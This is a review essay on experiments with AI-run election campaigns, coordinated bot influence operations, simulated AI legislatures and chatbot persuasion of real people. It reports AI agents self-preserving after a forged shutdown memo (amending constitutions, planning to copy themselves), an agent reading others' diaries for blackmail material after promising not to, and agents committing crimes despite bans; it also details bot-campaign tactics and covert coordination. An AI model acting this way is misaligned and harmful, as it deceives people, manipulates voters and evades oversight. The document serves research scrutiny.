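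The campaign took place on an invented social network with 4,000 simulated citizens. Each had a profile of 40 traits, such as age, job and opinions, and a language model wrote its posts. Whenever a citizen read or reacted to something, a partly random formula determined whether its views changed. Simulated journalists and columnists read the network and quoted posts in their articles. Each team could run up to 40 bots, which looked like ordinary users but couldn't vote. The bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the network.

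Teams earned points when citizens changed their opinions or voting intentions, and when their posts attracted likes and reposts. Both kinds of points rewarded posting more. When a citizen's opinion changed, every team whose posts that citizen had read since its last change of state got credit, so a team with posts in everyone's feed earned points for changes it might not have caused. In a survey after the contest, seven students said they gave up their plans for "cohesive and subtle influence" and switched to spam.

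Some teams divided their bots into "attractors", which posted, and "boosters", which pushed those posts up the list of trending topics. Some invented extremist supporters of the other candidate to discredit that candidate. According to *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025), by the University of New South Wales, which ran the contest, some teams also shared servers to promote one another's posts. Points for likes didn't depend on which candidate a post supported, so even opposing teams could have gained by trading likes, which would have been collusion at the citizens' expense.

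### What changed the votes in Kingston

Hawthorne won narrowly. The organisers then ran the election again without the teams' posts, and Castillo won. UNSW gives the difference between the two runs as 1.7% of the vote, and Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative*, an article by the organisers, gives it as 1.78%. They concluded that the bots had changed the result. (Vassar and colleagues' paper is mainly about teaching and gives no election result.)

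One extra run is too little to support that conclusion. Chance affects what the citizens write and whether they change their minds, so two runs with identical campaigns would also differ. As a rough guide, if 4,000 citizens each tossed a fair coin, a candidate's share would differ by 1.7 points or more between two elections about one time in eight. The real variation in Kingston could be smaller, because the citizens started with fixed opinions, or larger, because they influenced one another. Running each version of the election twenty times would show whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

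Even a reliable difference of 1.7% would be hard to interpret, because the organisers removed both sides' posts together. Hawthorne's bots and Castillo's may each have moved hundreds of citizens, but in opposite directions, or they may have moved hardly any. To find out, the organisers could remove only one side's posts and measure how much the vote changes.

The organisers judged which tactics worked by watching the teams, who changed many things at once, so the effect of any one tactic is hard to isolate. Criticism of an opponent attracted more reactions than praise for a candidate. *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) quotes organiser Rahat Masood as saying that "timing was everything", because some teams gained influence by posting while their rivals were offline. The winning team identified undecided citizens and sent them both positive and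 negative messages. These tactics are plausible as campaign advice, but earning reactions and points doesn't show that they would win votes.

Vassar and colleagues had hoped that building bots would make students better at recognising them, but the students' confidence in their ability to do so didn't increase. After the contest, students also reported less guilt and anxiety about spreading misinformation, though only 83 of the 256 who answered the first survey answered the second. For the next contest, Vassar and colleagues suggest smaller rewards for each additional post and a defensive phase in which teams hunt for rival bots. The first change would be similar to a regulator giving less weight to the volume of submissions.

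The students' behaviour is probably more informative than the citizens', because the students were real people competing for prizes. They found out within four weeks what the scoring rewarded.

### Coordination without a plan

People organised Kingston's bots. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied whether AI agents could organise an influence operation themselves. The experiment placed 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, on a simulated version of X. Ten operators had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 agents played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election, and half of them sympathised with the operators' side.

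Orlando and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the operators had the same goal but didn't know who their teammates were. In the second, they had a list of teammates. In the third, they also planned together. Every five rounds, each operator reviewed the results and made three recommendations, and a separate agent combined these into a five-point strategy. The researchers ran each condition three times, with 50 rounds per run.

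| | Same goal only | List of teammates | List and joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that promoted a teammate | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what operators reposted (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reposts by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average number of posts in a chain of reposts and replies | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

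Once the operators knew their teammates, planning had no further effect on whom they promoted. But planning still helped them reach other people, as the list of teammates alone achieved only about 40% to 60% of the total improvement on the other four measures. Orlando and colleagues' conclusion that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as planning therefore holds only for whom the operators promoted.

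Even the operators without a list promoted one another in 82% of their reposts, although teammates made up only about a fifth of the other accounts. They could probably recognise each other by their hashtag, which nobody else used at first. An investigator looking for messages between the operators would find none in the first two conditions. Similar wording would be a better clue, since the operators' posts scored about 0.9 on a similarity scale, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users' posts.

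The list may not have caused the improvement in the second condition. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but their appendix describes the second prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents may have promoted one another because the prompt asked them to. Testing a prompt that adds only the list of names, with no further instruction, would show which explanation is right.

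The operation also had no opponent. If a second group had promoted the other candidate, the extra reposts might have gone to both sides equally, or ordinary users might have stopped reposting either side. Even without a rival, better coordination didn't bring the operators a more varied audience or more frequent comments from ordinary users.

### Models persuading models

*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) put two rival candidates and 16 voters on another imitation of X, where they all saw the same feed and argued for several simulated days. Eight different models played the voters. At the end of each day, the agents could vote or abstain. Bao required a vote only after the last day, and some models abstained even then. Another agent invented news, including scandals about the leading candidate on the fourth and eighth days.

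When Bao kept the voters' profiles the same and changed the models behind the candidates, Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its elections, GPT-4.1 mini won two of four and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost all four. But when Bao varied the profiles, Gemini and GPT each won two elections, lost two and tied two. With only 11 elections in total, the first result may reflect one favourable set of voters, and Bao says it could be chance.

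Bao had a separate model label the agents' messages to one another, using a list of 25 persuasion techniques. Appeals to credibility, emotion and logic were the most common, and most of the models used nearly the whole range. The most active models received the most labels, so the counts don't show which model is most manipulative. They also don't show which techniques worked, because Bao didn't connect the techniques to changes in votes.

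Each simulated voter had a score from −100 to 100 on each of six political issues, such as immigration and economic policy, and Bao chose candidates with nearly opposite scores. Yet most models' votes bore little relation to how closely a candidate's views matched their own. Real voters usually prefer candidates who agree with them, so a simulation whose voters don't will probably exaggerate what a campaign can achieve. Bao found some signs of a link between views and votes in another part of the data and leaves the question open.

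In some runs, the agents fixated on "ink", apparently meaning signed, written policy documents. "No ink, no vote" became a slogan, and eventually most messages were about it. The network had no way to post such a document, so candidates' supporters could only claim that one existed, and a demand that sounds like healthy scepticism could not be met. Agents that copy one another, as in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, can turn a chance phrase into the main issue of an election.

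### How well simulated voters stand in for people

A campaign model and a simulated voter learned from much of the same text, so the voter may favor a speech because it reads like a language model's writing. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, one model played both the candidates and the voters. In Bao's, the models that played candidates also played some of the voters. El and Zou used different models for the campaign and the voters but acknowledge that the voters might still prefer writing in their own style.

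One of El and Zou's extra experiments gives tentative evidence for this. They trained GPT-4o-mini to write sales pitches and social media posts that would please an audience also played by GPT-4o-mini. With the original set of characters, learning from the audience's comments no longer gave better results than learning from its choices alone. Perhaps much of what Qwen and Llama learned from the comments was GPT-4o-mini's taste, which GPT-4o-mini already had. They say this needs more testing.

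The simulated voters were also unlike a real electorate. El and Zou drew the 20 characters from a collection that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The voters belonged to no party, had no friends to talk to, and couldn't look anything up. El and Zou expect that real people, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish invented claims and so reduce the misconduct.

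Some evidence points the other way. El and Zou cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects from 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results. This suggests that models can roughly predict which messages work better than others. But the correlation doesn't show that they predict the size of the effects accurately. Tripling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged, but would make the predictions useless for judging whether bots could change the result of a close election.

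El and Zou also tested their trained Llama model on people, but only with sales pitches. Thirty-eight people compared pairs of descriptions of 49 products and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices. That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the 5.9 points in the simulation, and it is the best validation in any of these studies. But few people have lifelong loyalties to a product such as a watch strap, as some voters do to a party, and no rival's advert attacked the product. The test also measured only which text people preferred, so it doesn't show that false claims caused the preference.

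| Study | Connection to real people | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | People judged sales pitches, and human labels agreed with the automatic ones on 18 of 20 speeches for each kind of misconduct | Whether people prefer the trained models' campaign speeches |
| Vassar and colleagues | Students ran the campaigns | Whether people change their minds as the citizens did |
| Orlando and colleagues | Ordinary users' profiles came from real accounts, and the operators' tactics resembled those of known operations | Whether real users would spread the hashtag as readily |
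| Bao | National surveys guided the choice of political issues | Whether the labels were right, and whether the votes were realistic |

Some of these findings depend more than others on how the voters were simulated. How operators treat their teammates depends very little on the voters, so Orlando and colleagues' result could carry over to real networks even if the ordinary users were unrealistic. What a campaign model learns to write depends heavily on what its audience rewards, as El and Zou's second audience showed. The number of votes a campaign moves depends entirely on the voters. In Kingston, the organisers chose the formula for how easily a citizen changed its mind, and a different choice could have made 7 million posts decisive or irrelevant.

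## Simulated legislatures and self-governing groups of AI agents

Researchers have also had AI agents form governments and pass laws. The agents propose rules, vote on them and, in some experiments, amend their own constitution. In most of these experiments, researchers study how the agents use their votes and whether written rules keep them from abusing power. These are more basic questions than whether majority votes go round in cycles, which can happen in theory when members want different things.

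### Lawmaking for points

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave groups of language models a short story with a legal problem, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. (The name comes from Nomic, a game in which the players change the rules as they play.) In each of five rounds per story, every agent proposed a law, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earned the agents 5 each. The agents had no ideology, and they could see all earlier proposals, votes and scores.

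Hota and Jokinen compared groups of five copies of one model with groups of ten different models. Their measures included:

- Self-vote rate: the share of rounds in which an agent votes for its own proposal.
- Reciprocity index: how often an agent votes for someone who voted for it in the previous round, as a share of its chances to do so.
- Coalition switch rate: how often an agent joins or leaves the winning side from one round to the next.
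- Vote volatility: how often an agent changes its vote from one round to the next.

The last column of this table shows what agents that voted at random would score in groups of five and ten.

| Measure | Five copies of one model | Ten different models | Random voting (five, ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-votes | up to 0.87 | 0.03 to 0.44 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Reciprocity | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.20, 0.10 |
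| Coalition switching | 0.36 | 0.39 | – |
| Vote changes | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.80, 0.90 |

Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models makes agents less self-centred and their coalitions more fluid. Vote changes differ greatly between mixed and uniform groups, and group size explains little of that difference. But coalition switching hardly differs, and group size explains part of the gap in reciprocity. It also explains all of the gap in the share of possible voting links that agents use. Each agent casts one vote, so five agents always use 5 of 20 links (0.25) and ten always use 10 of 90 (0.11). Hota and Jokinen report exactly these values and interpret them as denser support within uniform groups.

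The scoring also rewarded deadlock. If five agents all vote for themselves, every round is a tie and each agent earns 5 points. If they pass a law every round and take turns winning, each earns 2 on average. An agent that breaks the deadlock by voting for a rival makes that rival the winner and loses its own 5 points, so universal self-voting is an equilibrium. The copies of Llama 2, which voted for themselves 87% of the time, may therefore have been using the highest-scoring strategy, though it would have failed anyone who needed a law. The mixed groups chose a winner in 90 of 120 rounds, so they worked better as legislatures even though they did worse on points.

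Some models were much better than others at getting laws passed. In the mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each, a difference far too large to be chance. No statistical test exists for the difference between mixed and uniform groups, because each uniform group played each story only once.

### When an alliance counts as stable

Frequent vote changes don't show whether agents would ever settle. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested this with six agents that sorted themselves into teams to answer quiz questions. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models. One agent at a time could change teams. Guo and colleagues called an arrangement Nash-stable if no agent wanted to join another team or work alone, given where the others were. They counted an episode as unstable if the agents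 were still moving after 30 rounds.

The experiment had 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six procedures. When the agents simply stated their preferences, 41.8% of episodes ended in a stable arrangement. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a five-step procedure for comparing the teams' skills and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%. Agents using the five-step procedure also gave more consistent answers when asked the same question again. Guo and colleagues argue that this consistency matters more for stability than good judgement does.

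In Guo and colleagues' formula, a team's value is the average of its best scores in three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members, and the members share the value equally. With the skill scores printed in the paper, every agent gets more than 0.5 by working alone and less than 0.2 in any team. All six should therefore work alone, yet the paper describes stable teams of several agents. Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents, so the 73.2% measures how often agents said they were content to stay, and staying may not have been in their interest.

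Nash stability also considers only one departure at a time, so a governing coalition could pass the test and still collapse if two parties left together. Core stability covers joint departures, but the reported rates don't use it.

### Negotiating a real coalition agreement

Unlike the two experiments above, *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) gave its agents political aims. The agents represented the three parties that formed the government of Flanders, in Belgium, after the 2019 election. Ordinary chatbots are too agreeable to defend a party for long, so Van Mulders and colleagues trained a separate version of Gemma 3, an openly available model, for each party. They trained each version first to speak as its party and then to prefer the party's answers to neutral or opposing ones. Each agent could also look up passages in its party's manifesto.

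The parties negotiated through a formateur, the person who leads coalition talks. For each of 22 policy areas, the party agents stated their positions, and the formateur drafted an agreement and revised it over four rounds. Van Mulders and colleagues repeated the negotiation three times. Another model then traced each provision back to the manifestos. A party got 3 points for a promise that survived intact, 2 for one that survived in weaker form and 1 for a share in a compromise.

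| Party | Share of the coalition's seats | Average share of influence in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

The smaller parties did better than their seats alone would suggest. This result is plausible because even the smallest party, with 16 seats, could have ended the coalition's majority by leaving. The coalition had 70 of 124 seats and needed 63.

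But N-VA's lead was partly a result of the simulation's design. The formateur ran on N-VA's model, with instructions to act as a neutral broker, and received figures on each party's voting power. In early tests, a formateur without party training had favoured the moderate parties despite those figures. Van Mulders and colleagues preferred the party-trained version because it took account of the parties' bargaining power. The formateur also judged whether the parties had reached a consensus, which gave it much of the power of an agenda setter.

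Of the simulated provisions, 9.9% were present in the agreement that the real parties signed, 35.9% were partly present and 54.2% were absent. Provisions that came straight from a manifesto matched the real agreement better than those that first appeared during the negotiation, of which only 4.0% were present. Many failures were invented details, such as a target of 1.15% of national income for education. In finance and budget, where provisions consist mostly of such details, only 1.1% were present.

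These figures need a baseline, because the real negotiators started from the same manifestos and promises picked at random from them would also match some of the time. Provisions that combined several parties' promises were the most likely to be at least partly present in the real agreement, at 59%, compared with 53% for promises that survived intact. This is weak evidence that the simulated negotiation added something. The comparison doesn't show how much of the real agreement the simulation missed. Gemma 3 also came out years after the agreement, so its training text may have included news about it.

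A model did all the grading, and no person checked a sample. The model graded each run twice and found nearly the same share of provisions present both times, but it could have made the same errors in both passes.

### A charter against power-seeking

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a constitution restrains AI legislators. Its simulated country had 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Each politician and citizen had a detailed life story with traumas, fears and a hidden agenda. The simulation covered ten legislative sessions, with a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth, accompanied by rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to allies.

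Srinivasan and Patapati varied three features:

- The electoral system was either first-past-the-post or proportional representation.
- The constitution was either a minimal charter with weak enforcement or a longer one that protected the opposition, put public welfare first and required a supermajority for changes in procedure.
- Debate was either free or led by the mediator, an AI agent that looked for common ground and drafted compromises.

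A Power-Preservation Index measured restraint. A program scanned speeches, bills and media reports for eight kinds of self-serving or anti-democratic language, such as a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate. It rated the severity of each instance as low, medium or high and added up the weighted scores.

| Under first-past-the-post | Minimal charter, free debate | Longer charter, free debate | Longer charter, mediator |
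|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The longer charter halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again. Srinivasan and Patapati published no results for proportional representation, so the effect of the electoral system is unknown. They also published none for the mediator with the minimal charter, so the mediator might have done as well without the longer charter.

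The bigger problem is that the charter's principles were part of the instructions given to the legislators and the prime minister. These told them to avoid "procedural manipulation that privileges incumbents", and the index counted language that proposed such manipulation. The agents used less of this language when told to avoid it, which shows that the model follows instructions, but a human constitution has to restrain politicians who would rather ignore it. The longer charter also let the simulation veto actions that broke the principles, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the vetoes from that of the instructions.

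In one of the market experiments, which measured results instead of language, a written ban without penalties had no reliable benefit. A fairer test of the charter would build it into the voting procedure, leave it out of the agents' instructions, and count the laws passed and rivals excluded.

Much of the misconduct was also scripted in the agents' life stories. These specified "moral breaking points" at which an agent might abandon its principles, and trigger phrases such as "emergency powers" that could make it lose its composure. In one run with the minimal charter, a legislator began with a bill full of audits and whistleblower protections, but by the fourth session wanted the Treasury to move money without committee approval. This is a believable portrayal of a politician under pressure, which is what the model had been instructed to produce.

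The paper also leaves unclear how many runs were averaged. It describes several per configuration, but the settings in its appendix list one. The appendix's example of a successful debate under the longer charter has the file name of a run with the minimal charter. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the 75% reduction is weak evidence about constitutions.

### One set of rules, different models

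The company Emergence AI instead kept the rules the same and changed the models. Its *Emergence World*, published in May 2026, simulated five towns of ten agents each, with the same roles and the same bans on theft, violence, arson and deception in every town. According to Spider's Web's *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (2026), a Polish news report, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in 15 days. Those on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683, and those on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 in four days before the whole town died out. The bans seem to have restrained one model and not the others, but each model had only one town, so chance could explain some of the difference.

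Agents in the peaceful town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, fewer than six votes per proposal, and 98% were in favour. Agreement in the Gemini town ranged from 55% to 85%, and the town with several models had the most disputes. Near-unanimous approval might mean that the proposals were good, but agents that tend to conform would also approve bad ones.

A second experiment, Emergence World 2, tested how such towns respond to false information. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes eight towns of ten agents each. Seven towns used a single model each, and one used a mixture of models. Angelo (2026) also reports eight simulations in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, but Barkley (2026) reports seven in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*.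 The agents had a town hall, a bank and a currency. They had to pay for energy, and the company deleted any agent that went 24 hours without it.

On the tenth day, the researchers sent a forged memorandum in the town hall's name, claiming that human lawmakers were planning to shut down leading AI projects, including the town and its residents. The agents had access to real daily news, but every town reacted before anyone checked the claim. In the town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agents passed a constitutional amendment within 78 minutes and five more later. They also voted unanimously to dissolve the bank, passed a law on "holographic preservation" and planned to copy themselves to a parallel world that didn't exist.

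A supermajority rule would not have saved the bank, because the vote was unanimous. A compulsory delay between proposal and vote might have helped, but agents can keep repeating a false claim after it has been corrected. In the DeepSeek town, an agent established within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed, and published the correction. Over the next five days, the town's agents still cited the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times, including 56 times by the agent that had published the correction. A legislature of AI agents would need a way to include corrections in every later discussion, for instance by attaching them to the original document.

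Three days after the memorandum, the researchers released a tool for searching other agents' private diaries and openly said it came from a hack. In the GPT-5.5 town, no agent used it to read a diary, and one offered a reward for proof that anyone had voted on the basis of leaked material. In the Qwen town, an agent announced that it would not read others' notes because integrity mattered more, then read them six times, looking for secrets and blackmail material. The agent's conduct contradicted its words, which is another reason to doubt an index that measures power-seeking by language.

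Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the results. It concludes that protection against manipulation should be built into the system around the agents instead of relying on their judgement. Qubit notes that the company sells services based on this idea, but also that the data are public. The study also had no control town that never received the forged memorandum. The timing makes it likely that the forgery caused the first amendment, but some of the later laws might have passed anyway.

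### Few runs, assigned roles and nothing real to lose

These experiments are small, and the agents' interests came from the researchers:

| Study | Size | Source of the agents' aims |
|---|---|---|
| Hota and Jokinen | 24 runs with mixed groups, 4 with each uniform group | Points |
| Guo and colleagues | 2,400 episodes with the same six agents | A request to compare teams |
| Van Mulders and colleagues | 3 runs | Party manifestos |
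| Srinivasan and Patapati | Unclear, possibly one run per configuration | Invented life stories |
| Emergence World 2 | One town per model or mixture | Ten assigned profiles |

The 2,400 episodes provide less information than 2,400 independent ones would, because Guo and colleagues ran 200 questions twice under each procedure. They set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the second run may often have repeated the first.

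Politicians obey a constitution partly because they could otherwise lose something they want to keep, such as their office or freedom. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is deletion in the Emergence towns, but it's doubtful that this threat worked. In the first experiment, the agents running on GPT-5-mini committed only two crimes but died out because they neglected their own survival. If agents don't act to avoid deletion, the threat of it probably won't deter them from breaking the law.

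Researchers could instead give people a stake in the outcome. Each agent could represent a volunteer whose payment depended on the laws the agents passed, and volunteers could replace agents that served them badly. The agents would then act for people with something to lose, as an agent working for a party or lobby would, and a charter would have to constrain agents that had been instructed to win.

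## Experiments on how AI persuasion moves people

Experiments with real people measure how easily voters change their minds, which researchers set themselves in simulated elections. Most of these experiments use one AI persuader and no opponent, so they show what each side in a contest could achieve alone. A few expose the same person to two opposed AI systems.

### AI against expert human persuaders

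*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

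The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points more than the control conversation, further than any group of people did:

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
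|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

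Hackenburg and colleagues think AI won because it supplied more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

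The limit changed length, speed and claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. The setting also favored AI, because participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. A friend or a trusted local politician might be more persuasive than a stranger.

### Why persuasive chatbots make less accurate claims

In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested ways of making chatbots more persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models information about the participant added less than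 half a point on average.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of one small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model, so a campaign may not need the biggest model.

They then checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. This study used real people, whereas El and Zou saw a weaker version of the pattern in simulated elections.

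In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion, so false claims didn't seem to persuade better than true ones. Participants rarely noticed the difference, as their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to its share of false claims. A model pushed to produce more claims most likely makes false ones because it runs out of good ones. If so, a campaign that insisted on accuracy would lose some influence to a rival that didn't.

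How much persuasive power an AI would lose by using only accurate arguments probably depends on the facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to about 4.6 points, while the decrease was still about 11. Nearly all the theories were false, so the rule mainly handicapped the side with the weaker facts.

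### Differences between models

Rival campaigns may not have equally persuasive agents. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in two experiments with Americans, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so their percentage-point results are not comparable with changes on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement.

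In an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants, chatbots raised support for a tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and the video by about 5.9, but the video figure is an estimate from an earlier experiment because the video failed to load. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which reported that earlier experiment, found no advantage for older chatbots over videos. The comparison favours the chatbots in one respect, since the video lasted at most a minute and a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words.

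A second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and newer models. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, with either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to use information:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
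| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

These averages have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain. But the gap between Claude and Grok also appears in the more precise results for the minimum wage alone, where Claude moved 16.7% of people and Grok moved 10.7%.

The results for GPT-5 conflict with the idea that more information always persuades better. Chen and colleagues also found that conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than those with fewer. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition, but this may be because chatbots suggest actions to people who are already changing their minds.

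### From opinions to votes

Ratings of candidates in an American presidential race moved less than opinions on policy. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that promoted one of two candidates (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). Over 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot for about six minutes in late summer 2024 (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). One candidate's supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards the opponent, and the other's supporters moved about 2.3. Science News reports that Harris voters moved further, while Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump voters did. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points.

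Few of the Americans changed how they planned to vote, because someone who rates the opposing candidate 14 instead of 10 will still vote for their own. The study also relied on volunteers and did not measure actual votes, as Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* points out.

Changing an opinion and prompting an action may also require different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations led more people to sign petitions, but the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.18 across eight strategies. With so few strategies, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, so the result is a reason not to assume a link, but it doesn't rule one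 out.

Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a September 2026 follow-up to the contest with human experts, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be chance. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

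### When one person hears both sides

No published experiment seems to have let rival campaigns' chatbots talk to the same voters. The nearest evidence comes from research on debate between AI systems, a method some researchers hope will help people supervise AI that knows more than they do.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite answers to questions about science or technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each copy wrote three messages of up to 100 words, and neither could see the other's latest message while writing its own. People chose an answer before and after reading the debate, and the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

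In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the answers. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The adviser could still have changed many minds, because it was assigned the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, and shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

The advocate with the true answer therefore had an advantage, so opposed advocates did not simply cancel each other out. This fits the theory of competition in persuasion, in which rivals can reveal more together than either would alone. But judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When Carro and colleagues asked a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose by about 8 points, which again could be chance.

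*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is closer to politics, since it recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Debate again led to more accurate judgements and fewer harmful changes of mind than a single adviser. The benefits were greatest for people with mainstream views. Both studies used questions that have a correct answer, unlike the question of how much tax the rich should pay.

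In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, and participants' belief in it rose by 11.9 points. The researchers then told participants that GPT-4o had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. The correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving it 3.2 points below where it had started (the figures don't add up exactly because they come from different calculations).

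The later argument seems to have outweighed the earlier one without completely erasing its effect. People who heard only the argument against their theory ended 12.9 points below their starting point, about ten points lower than those who heard both sides. In a parallel experiment with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, the difference was about six points. This comparison is rough because the AI had different instructions for the correction and the ordinary argument. The correction also had the researchers' authority behind it, which a rival campaign's chatbot would lack. No group heard the sides in the opposite order.

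Other evidence on the order of messages is indirect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) found that the second speaker had an advantage when models took turns, though the judges seem to have been models too. In 2010, before AI chatbots, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported something similar in people. Competing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together, but when days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

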